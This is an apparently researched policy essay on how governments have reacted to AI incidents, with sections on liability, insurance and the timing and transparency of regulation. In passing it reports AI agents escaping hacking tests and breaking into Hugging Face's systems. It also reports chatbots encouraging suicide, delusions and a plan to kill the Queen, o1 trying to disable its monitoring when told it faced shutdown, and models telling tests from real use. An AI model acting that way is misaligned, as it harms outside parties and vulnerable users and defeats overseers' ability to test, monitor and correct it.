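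Other causes contributed to the order. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* describes a concern about the systems that move money between banks, and reports that Mythos and similar models increased the pressure in the spring. OpenAI had also released a model with comparable hacking skill. Most leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, so the order partly extended an existing practice.

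Mythos therefore explains the order's timing and subject better than its content, which objections from the technology industry shaped at least as much. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded in June that concern about Mythos had done very little to change the administration's overall approach. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, took the opposite view after the summer's events. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, and waited for official approval before launching it broadly. In August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center argues that once every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic, a scheme is voluntary in name only. On that reading, the export letter changed developers' behaviour more than the order did.

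### The July intrusions

Officials who responded to the July intrusions named the incidents that had prompted them to act. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. On 3 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), they described the breach in detail, told the company to preserve 11 categories of records, and asked it to stop testing advanced hacking ability until it could show that it did so safely.

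A week later, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena and tied it directly to the breach. California also issued a subpoena.

None of these actions created a rule. The attorneys general relied on existing consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and a subpoena only obliges a company to hand over information. The breach clearly caused the inquiries, but it is still unknown whether they will lead to new duties for developers.

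A White House accord on AI followed on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and less than two months after the administration finished the framework that began with Mythos. The dates alone do not show how much the intrusions influenced the accord and how much the earlier policy did.

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. It can now demand documents, examine models and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The timing was partly a coincidence, because legislators had passed the Act in 2024 with a timetable for bringing it into force in phases. The office was also adding 38 staff as the incidents emerged, but it needed people to enforce the Act anyway.

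The intrusions did affect how the office used its new powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the first requests under the Act dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, but she did not name the companies.

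Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents had escaped from tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say a developer that lets an agent escape from a test may have failed to assess its risks properly, whatever the test's purpose. They expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. The European investigation was still preliminary in early December 2026, and the Commission had confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

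### Deaths linked to chatbots

Lawmakers responded more slowly to chatbots, but eventually set more demanding rules. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI, which offers AI companions. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. In January 2025 a California state senator introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, and Garcia campaigned for it. The governor signed it in October 2025. The law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide, and to remind users whom they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine.

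The evidence for a causal link is good, since a victim's mother helped argue for the bill. But the law passed 20 months after the death, and by then others had died. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI of serious concerns about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to AP's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). They had unusual leverage because their states can regulate nonprofits such as the one that controlled OpenAI.

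On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, calls this the broadest legal investigation that any state government had launched against an AI company. Florida sued OpenAI the same month, and eight more states followed in October. In their complaints, summarised in Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and helped, or failed to discourage, people who were planning suicide or violence. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for young users.

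No single event explains this sequence. It looks more like the history of road safety, in which officials treated each death as a private tragedy until similar deaths accumulated and they turned their attention to the manufacturer. Lawsuits could also serve some of the purposes that Lupo assigns to accident investigation, because a court can make a company disclose what it knew.

### Sexualised deepfakes

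The fourth case, which developed quickly, involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company had added an image generator to Grok in the summer of 2025. In late December, Grok began granting large numbers of requests to undress people in photographs that others had posted on X, Musk's social media platform. Researchers said some of the images appeared to show children. According to AP's *European Union opens investigation into Musk’s AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes* (2026), Grok's answers on X were public, which helped the images spread. Their visibility also made the misuse hard to overlook.

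In January, Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok. On 14 January, X said it would stop users from depicting people in revealing clothes, but only where the law forbade such images. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after the company added further safeguards. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January.

The Commission explicitly linked its investigation to the harm, saying that the risks appeared to have materialised and had exposed Europeans to serious harm. It again relied on an older law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* reports that investigators would also check whether X had assessed Grok's risks before introducing it, as the law requires for a major new feature. In the United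 States, the Take It Down Act, signed by Trump in May 2025, already made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

### Do security scares move governments faster?

| Event | Response | Time between them | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos, 7 April 2026 | Executive order, 2 June 2026 | 8 weeks | New order, voluntary for developers |
| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach, 21 July 2026 | Letter from 15 attorneys general, 3 August 2026 | 13 days | Existing state and federal laws |
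| A teenager dies after talking to a chatbot, February 2024 | California's SB 243, October 2025 | 20 months | New law, binding |
| Grok produces sexualised images, late December 2025 | EU investigation, 26 January 2026 | About a month | Existing EU law |

People who work on discrimination or transparency sometimes complain that governments rush to address security scares and neglect everyday unfairness. The table supports part of this complaint. Two alarms about hacking brought official action within weeks, and the announcement of Mythos did so before anyone was harmed.

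The federal government has treated unfairness very differently. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) named discrimination and bias among the dangers of irresponsible AI use, along with fraud and threats to national security. Trump revoked that order on taking office in 2025, and the order he signed in June 2026 does not mention discrimination. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that when xAI sued to overturn a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, the Justice Department intervened against the state.

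Part of the reason is political. The same administration acted quickly against a kind of bias it did care about. In July 2025, it issued an order barring federal agencies from using models with what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "ideological biases". Security concerns had an advantage because both parties shared them.

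Unfairness would be unlikely to produce a focusing event under any government. Suppose that a hiring program wrongly rejects 12% of qualified older applicants and 8% of qualified younger ones. Each rejection looks ordinary, and most applicants never learn that a program was involved. The pattern appears only when somebody compares thousands of decisions, and the harm can't be traced to a particular day. A company that discloses nothing about its system also keeps journalists from finding the story. A breach of a well-known company, by contrast, happens on a particular date and has a victim who can complain.

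Diffuse harms such as unfairness and opacity have also led to many guidelines and some binding laws. At least 60% of the 108 ethical guidelines that Lupo studied mention transparency, and at least 60% mention non-discrimination. These guidelines are not binding, and Lupo notes that companies may favour them for that reason. But the EU's AI Act is binding, and it protects fundamental rights and imposes transparency duties. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 without any single dramatic event prompting it, and some of its transparency duties for businesses began to apply in August 2026. Colorado's law is another binding response to unfairness. Laws about diffuse harms go through the ordinary legislative process, which takes years and gives opponents plenty of time to organise.

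The claim also fails because some security events drew little response. The mostly automated intrusion that a developer reported in November 2025 was a real attack, yet four months later the White House still wanted to leave AI companies largely alone. Sexual deepfakes, which hardly anyone would call a security threat, led to national bans within weeks.

In the quick responses, the problem was easy to picture and some office already had the power to act. The Treasury could call in the banks, and attorneys general can write letters and issue subpoenas without waiting for a legislature. This fits two of Chatham House's conditions, clear framing and existing institutions. Harm shared among the major powers seems to have mattered much less, as expected for national action. The one new binding law in the table was the slowest response.

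### Reasons for caution

Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they come from a search for events that people have connected with rules, which leaves out the events that led to nothing. If 100 alarming events happen and five lead to a law, someone who starts from the five laws will find an alarming event behind each one and may conclude that such events reliably produce laws, even though 95 of the 100 did not. Chatham House reduces this problem by including COVID-19 as a failure, but that is still a well-remembered crisis. Nobody has a list of the AI incidents that might have changed policy but did not.

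Some rules were also passed or proposed before the events that later get the credit. Illinois's governor signed the state's law on frontier models days before the Hugging Face breach. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* traces the EU's enforcement powers to dates fixed since 2024. California's legislature was already considering SB 243 when the deaths that worried the two attorneys general became public. Such events may still win a bill its last few votes or affect whom a regulator investigates first, but the rules would probably have existed without them, perhaps a little later or in a weaker form.

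A rule prompted by an incident may address only that kind of incident. The June order directs officials to decide which models it covers by testing their hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking might not be covered. The EU's investigation of Grok covers the version on X but not Grok's own website or app, where users can also make images, because the Digital Services Act applies only to the largest platforms. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the kind of test that had gone wrong. A long halt would have prevented another escape from such a test, but the company would have learned less about what its models could do.

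Haste adds to the problem. In late May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that if the government had no settled process when a serious AI threat appeared, it would improvise one under political pressure and probably overreach. The export letter came 17 days later. Its restrictions applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a foreign spy, and people who were using Fable to repair software lost access to it. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had told companies for years that remote access to software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers has challenged the letter in court. The controls lasted less than three weeks. The aviation agency based its language tests on seven accidents instead of one, but introduced them seven years after the last of those crashes.

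## Whether rules are needed, and how soon

Hurried rules such as the export letter themselves do harm. Governments should risk this only if companies would otherwise leave serious dangers in place (premise 3) and waiting for a better rule would do more harm than a hurried one (premise 5).

### Why a developer may do too little

An externality can leave a risk in place even when nobody is foolish or malicious. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $3 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 10% to 5%. The expected harm falls from $10 million to $5 million, so the precaution is worth more to society than it costs. But if the developer bears only a fifth of any harm and strangers bear the rest, its own expected loss falls by only $1 million, from $2 million to $1 million. The developer would lose money by taking the precaution, so it doesn't take it.

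The same developer would take a precaution that cost $500,000. Premise 3 therefore requires only that companies stop adding precautions while further care would still be worthwhile for everyone, not that they be careless. The law also does not have to make the developer bear the whole harm. In this example, the more expensive precaution pays for itself once the developer bears three-fifths of the harm.

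Economists usually recommend making whoever creates a risk pay for it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares AI with carbon dioxide. A tax works for carbon because each tonne adds about the same, roughly known amount to the damage, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, by contrast, nobody can say how much risk a given training run adds, but people can often trace a harm to the system that caused it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise counts catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies leave out when they decide what to build and release.

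The externality is much smaller when the victims are customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that involve a company's product from those that do not, and finds that market pressure already does much to prevent the first kind. PocketOS could switch to another coding agent after it lost its data, but Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and could not have protected itself by choosing a different supplier.

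### Competition and private knowledge

Competition can make precautions more expensive for a developer. Suppose the $3 million precaution also delays a release, and the developer loses $4 million in profit to a rival. The precaution would now cost the developer $7 million and prevent an expected harm of $5 million, so the developer would refuse to take it even if it had to pay for all of the harm. Society loses little from the delay, because the rival earns the profit instead. A rule that binds both companies removes most of this problem, since neither can gain by skipping the precaution.

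In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about developers that slow down to restrict dangerous capabilities or protect their models from theft. Safety research has a related problem. Weil (2024) explains in *The limits of liability* that rivals can use a company's safety discoveries without paying for them, so each company has less reason to look for them.

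Concern for their reputation does give AI companies a reason to be careful, but they share that reputation with the rest of the industry. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, which hurt the whole nuclear industry. A careless AI developer would bear only part of the damage from such an accident because its careful competitors would suffer too.

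Outsiders also know too little to apply pressure. Customers, insurers and regulators mostly have to rely on the developer's own tests, and the prospect of a lawsuit may discourage testing, because a company that finds a danger creates a document that a victim's lawyer can use. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, "actively perverse" in some respects, and notes that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

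This effect is real but not universal. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) advises companies to write down their risk assessments, because a documented analysis can be a good defence against a charge of recklessness. Anthropic searched its own records after the Hugging Face breach and published what it found. The argument for a rule therefore rests on the developers that will not look for problems unless they are required to.

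### Who is liable when nobody meant to break in

Someone who knowingly breaks into another company's computers commits a crime. Alston & Bird (2026), an American law firm, considers the law less clear when the intruder is an AI agent that exceeded its instructions.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes intentional acts. Cohen and colleagues point to one clause with a lower standard, which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless to switch off safeguards, give a highly capable model hacking tasks and leave it a link to the outside. But the access itself must still be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to access Hugging Face's systems.

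*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) asks why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under this law, and how the breach differed from the Morris worm. The worm, an experimental program, copied itself across university, government and military computers in 1988, and an appeal court upheld its creator's conviction. Cohen and colleagues cite the same case, along with a 2021 ruling that a claim against Porsche had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update did unintended damage to a car. Morris and Porsche each deliberately sent a program to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI tried to contain its agents, though it did so badly. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. The executive order of June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI agents, but it cannot change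 what the Act requires prosecutors to prove.

British law has a similar weakness. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), this may leave a gap where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that causes damage.

Philosophers call the general problem a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. It arises when neither the developer nor the user could predict what the machine would do, and the law does not recognise the machine as having a mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that pursues a lawful goal by hiring people online, each of whom does one innocent-looking part of a crime. Neither the people hired nor the user has criminal intent.

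Krook also discusses a 2021 case in which Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise", and police later arrested him, armed with a crossbow, in royal grounds. A person who had encouraged Chail in this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Krook would close this gap in the law by holding developers, users and hired workers liable in some cases without proof of intent. He considers punishing the AI system itself impractical.

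Outside criminal law, a victim can sue for negligence without proving that anyone meant harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary safety standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts judge a company by what would have been reasonable. Mishcon de Reya adds that the next company whose agent escapes will find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen the result. The responsibility gap depends on harm being hard to foresee, so each well-publicised incident narrows it.

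A victim still has to notice the intrusion, find out who caused it, and prove fault. Mondaq observes that one company may have built the model, another the software around it, and a third the platform it ran on. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* also notes that software companies disclaim all liability in contracts that customers cannot negotiate. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago, but have let them stand for software.

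Legislators have mostly chosen not to fill these gaps. California's SB 1047 would have made some developers liable for harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, drops the focus on liability and caps financial penalties at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have given people harmed by AI the same protection as those harmed by other technologies.

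In misuse cases such as fraud or spying, intent is easy to establish, but the law often cannot reach the offender, who may be abroad, penniless or working for a government. The developer that sold the tool may owe the victim nothing, and in that case the harm is an externality of its business. Premise 3 therefore holds for misuse as well as for unexpected behaviour, where the law often finds nobody liable.

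### Liability and insurance as the alternative

Weil accepts the externality argument but wants to address the problem mainly through the courts. He proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system does even if it took reasonable care. A regulator has to write down good practice in advance and usually knows less about the technology than the companies it regulates. A company that expects to pay for every harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, including methods that no regulator has heard of. Ordinary negligence law gives no such incentive, because a company can satisfy it by following established practice.

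A company that caused a catastrophe would go bankrupt before it could pay for all the harm, so the threat of damages beyond that point would not affect its decisions. Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He calls these accidents near misses, although they do cause some harm. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

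Courts would probably resist such an award. American law usually reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and judges dislike awards that are a high multiple of the actual harm, which in this case would be 200 times. The figure of 0.2% would also be largely guesswork. Weil replies that any regulator deciding how strict to be must make the same guess before a failure has supplied any evidence. That is a good reply to people who favour regulation, but it does not make the guess more accurate.

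Weil concedes other limits. His scheme fails if a catastrophe comes without smaller accidents first. Courts cannot deal with harms that have many remote causes, such as when one company's release pushes its rivals to hurry. Developers might move abroad, and governments are often immune from lawsuits. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives tort law the smaller role of filling gaps until proper regulation exists. Two years later, Ramakrishnan still described the regulation of how developers build and release these models as "anemic", which leaves tort law to govern by default.

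Insurance could turn a distant threat of damages into a yearly bill. An insurer can charge careless companies more, inspect them, and refuse to cover those that ignore its advice. Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the example of Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. All three have ties to a company that insures AI, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

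Trout's longer study is more cautious. Insurance also creates moral hazard (people take less care when someone else will pay). It reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and prices outweigh that effect, and critics have found insurers that charged too little to win customers or made only superficial checks. Trout estimates that private insurers could cover a single company for at most about $20 billion. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the catastrophes people fear most. He concludes that the market will not solve this alone, and suggests a law requiring the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own.

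According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a news report in April 2026 found that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. CSIS calls this regulating by withdrawal, since a business that cannot insure an activity may have to give it up. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more hopeful, because insurers were also nervous about hacking in the 2010s and their demands helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the cyber insurance market.

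Insurance also depends on liability, because a developer that never has to compensate strangers has little reason to buy cover for harming them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) makes this point to California's advisers. Most versions of the alternative need new law. Weil wants legislators to settle strict liability in advance and to require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

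These proposals are forms of AI governance, so their supporters disagree with regulators about premise 4, not premise 3. Only people who think today's courts, insurers and reputational pressure are enough have to reject premise 3. Their position is reasonable for ordinary errors that hurt paying customers, but hard to defend for large harms to people who aren't customers.

### Acting early or waiting

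Premise 5 concerns a problem that David Collingridge described in a 1980 book, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, its effects are hard to foresee. By the time they are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, so it is hard to change. Bengio and colleagues' evidence dilemma is a version of this in which the technology also improves faster than researchers can study it. At least 700 million people a week were already using leading AI systems when Bengio and colleagues wrote.

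The EU's AI Act illustrates both sides of the dilemma. The European Commission proposed it 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through the legislative process. Regulators could not enforce those rules until more than five years after the proposal. A government that waits until a danger is obvious will therefore still need years to pass a law.

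Some harms also cannot be undone. Nobody can recall a published model or bring back people killed in an attack. Waiting can therefore do much more harm than a mistaken rule, which legislators can amend, though this may be slow. The possibility of irreversible harm does not always justify early action, however, since almost anything might lead to a disaster.

Whether to act now or wait depends on the cost of acting and on the likelihood and size of the harm it would prevent. Suppose that acting now costs 2, in any unit. There is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and it will take a year to find out. If the government waits and the risk is high, society suffers a harm of 30 that early action would have prevented, and the government still has to spend the 2. If the risk is low, waiting costs nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × (30 + 2) = 6.4, compared with 2 for acting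 now.

| Assumptions | Cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 6.4 |
| The harm is 8 instead of 30 | 2 | 2 |
| The chance of high risk is 5% instead of 20% | 2 | 1.6 |
| Early rules prevent only half the harm | 5 | 6.4 |
| Early rules cost 7, but later ones still cost 2 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Rules cost 7 whenever they come | 7 | 7.4 |

Waiting is better if the harm is below 8 or the chance of high risk is below about 6%. If early rules cost 7, perhaps because legislators do not yet know what to target, the two choices are nearly equal. People who agree that AI might do serious harm can therefore disagree about premise 5 because some expect early rules to be expensive or ineffective.

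The example also assumes that a year of waiting settles the matter. Waiting is useful only if someone uses the time to collect evidence. If the matter is still unsettled after a year, the government faces the same choice with more people depending on the technology.

### How fast AI has moved

If AI improves quickly, what people can do with it changes more during a year of waiting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

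Todd's forecasts were among the faster ones, but AI still improved faster than he predicted. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, but it could do so by April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

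Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60%, and a later correction put the result at 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters can evidently predict a year of progress fairly well, but they most underestimated hacking, which is one of the abilities that matter most for misuse.

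All of these forecasts concern what AI can do or how much money it earns, not how much harm it causes. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that AI progress by 2030 would slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

### What 272 experts expected

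Saeri and colleagues asked specialists directly about harm, using the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

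The experts did this once for a future in which companies and governments carry on as they are, and once for a future in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
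| Competitive pressure | 17% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. With practical efforts to reduce the risks, five still exceeded 10% and none fell below 5%. If these estimates are right, even modest measures are very valuable. Cutting the chance of a $100 billion loss, the smallest that counts as a catastrophe, by 10 percentage points saves $10 billion on average.

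The estimates are probably too high. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even after practical efforts to prevent it, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are likely to overlap and that their survey did not ask about the combined chance. People who must divide points among five boxes may also put a few in each, which would inflate the estimate for the rarest outcome. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and worried people are more likely to do so. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, only a fifth completed the survey.

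Saeri and colleagues note that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though they were asked about something far worse, such as the deaths of 800 million people. Todd found that superforecasters were the group that had underestimated AI progress most, so their estimates are not clearly more reliable than the experts'. Neither group has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

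If the panel's estimates were ten times too high, the practical efforts in the example would still save an average of $1 billion. That could cover the cost of many modest rules, but not of one that delayed a valuable industry by a year. The study does not show which rules those should be, because it did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost. Each expert may also have understood "practical, cost-effective efforts" differently.

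Its results on responsibility are less speculative and are relevant to premise 3. The experts judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for preventing them to governments and developers of general-purpose models. This arrangement is normal in aviation too, where passengers suffer when aircraft fail, and engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing failures. Saeri and colleagues argue that in aviation and similar industries, compulsory standards and liability give the responsible people a reason to act, and that AI mostly lacks such mechanisms.

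### The case for waiting

Sceptics point out that experts have also overestimated AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. They did not, and forecasters now expect the profession to grow. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, concludes that governments should not legislate on such guesses.

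Hinton's explanation of his mistake makes it less useful as evidence for either side. The programs learned to read scans, and he says American regulators have approved about a hundred of them. But cheaper scans led hospitals to order more, and radiologists turned out to do much besides reading them. He was roughly right about what the programs could do but wrong about the effect on jobs. His mistake is a good reason to distrust forecasts of unemployment, but a weaker reason to distrust forecasts of hacking, because a model may break into a company on the same day it becomes able to.

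Hanania makes a broader argument from the same distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He grants that the people who predicted AI would improve rapidly were right, but asks where the growth, job losses and upheaval are. The phrase "normal technology" comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. If they are right, governments will have time to see problems develop and respond.

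However, harm can spread faster than benefit. A hospital may need years to reorganise around a new tool, while a criminal only needs to download it. The July intrusions happened before AI had changed the economy much. The argument that AI is a normal technology is therefore a strong reason to oppose emergency laws on employment, but a weak reason to oppose rules on hacking tests or biological weapons. Normal technologies such as cars and aircraft are also subject to many rules.

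Another worry is that early rules will be wrong and hard to remove. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost $100,000. The fixed computing thresholds in the American state laws could therefore be out of date within a few years. The same trend also supports acting early, because a regulator has only a few companies to watch while training is expensive and will have more to watch as it gets cheaper.

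Rules can also concentrate power. A $2 million compliance bill is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it takes a fifth of the revenue of a company with $10 million. Kembery fears that over-regulation would entrench a few people's values. This concern applies most where evidence is scarce, because those who write the rules then have to rely on their own values. Exempting small developers reduces the burden on them but leaves some dangerous models outside the law. The Delphi panel put concentration of power among the gravest risks even without new rules, so the risk that rules will add to it is more a reason to write them carefully than to have none.

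Many critics ask only that policy be based on evidence. This is hard to oppose if it means using the best evidence available. But if it means doing nothing until harm is proven, it rewards companies for not looking for harm, since developers hold most of the evidence. It also requires proof only for acting, although nobody has shown that waiting is safe. One option is to start with rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure requirements, which are relatively cheap and easy to reverse.

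Governments can also write a rule now that takes effect only when tests find a specified danger. In the earlier example, suppose that preparing such a rule costs 0.5 and that the tests always give warning in time. The expected cost is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9, lower than for acting now or waiting. But if the tests miss half of the real dangers, the expected cost rises to 3.9, and acting now is again the better choice. The conditional rule is the best choice only if the tests miss fewer than about 18% of the dangers. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so governments cannot assume that tests will be that reliable.

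## What transparency measures offer and what they cost

A government that wants better evidence before it makes stricter rules can require AI companies to tell outsiders about their systems, risks and failures. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, California's governor asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern frontier models. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know and independent people can check it. SB 53 requires several of the disclosures the report discusses.

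### What developers disclose, and to whom

| Measure | What outsiders can learn | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | A model's abilities, test results, known risks and safeguards | The public |
| Published safety framework | Which dangers the developer tests for, and what it will do if it finds them | The public |
| Incident report | What went wrong, and when | A regulator, sometimes the public |
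| Outside audit | Whether the developer's claims are true and its practices adequate | The developer's board in full, others in summary |
| Confidential report | Plans, security measures and test results too sensitive to publish | A regulator |

A deployer can learn from a system card which harmful requests a model refuses and how often testers got past the refusals. A hospital could use this to decide whether it needs its own filters. A criminal could use it to pick the most helpful model, though trying several would work too. System cards can also reveal behaviour that few customers would think to test for. Bommasani and colleagues cite OpenAI's card for its model o1. When testers gave o1 evidence that it was being monitored and would be shut down, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. But a card covers only what the developer tested, and Anthropic had never tested its models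 under the conditions that led to its 2026 intrusions.

A safety framework is a developer's plan for managing severe risks. Landolt and colleagues note that the leading developers' frameworks name levels of ability at which they will add safeguards or withhold a model. These commitments help against misuse because the developer agrees to restrict access before a valuable launch is at stake. For unexpected behaviour, the most useful parts cover activity inside the company, since the Hugging Face breach came from internal testing. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover the internal use of frontier models and the protection of unreleased weights, according to the National Law Review.

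Incident reports describe failures and misuse after they happen. Reports of misuse let other developers look for the same criminals and techniques. Reports of unexpected behaviour may be more valuable, because they can reveal a danger nobody knew to test for. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a regulator can define incidents by their damage, such as injury or financial loss, without first listing every possible cause. New York will accept reports from the public as well as from developers, and each report must record whether the incident involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

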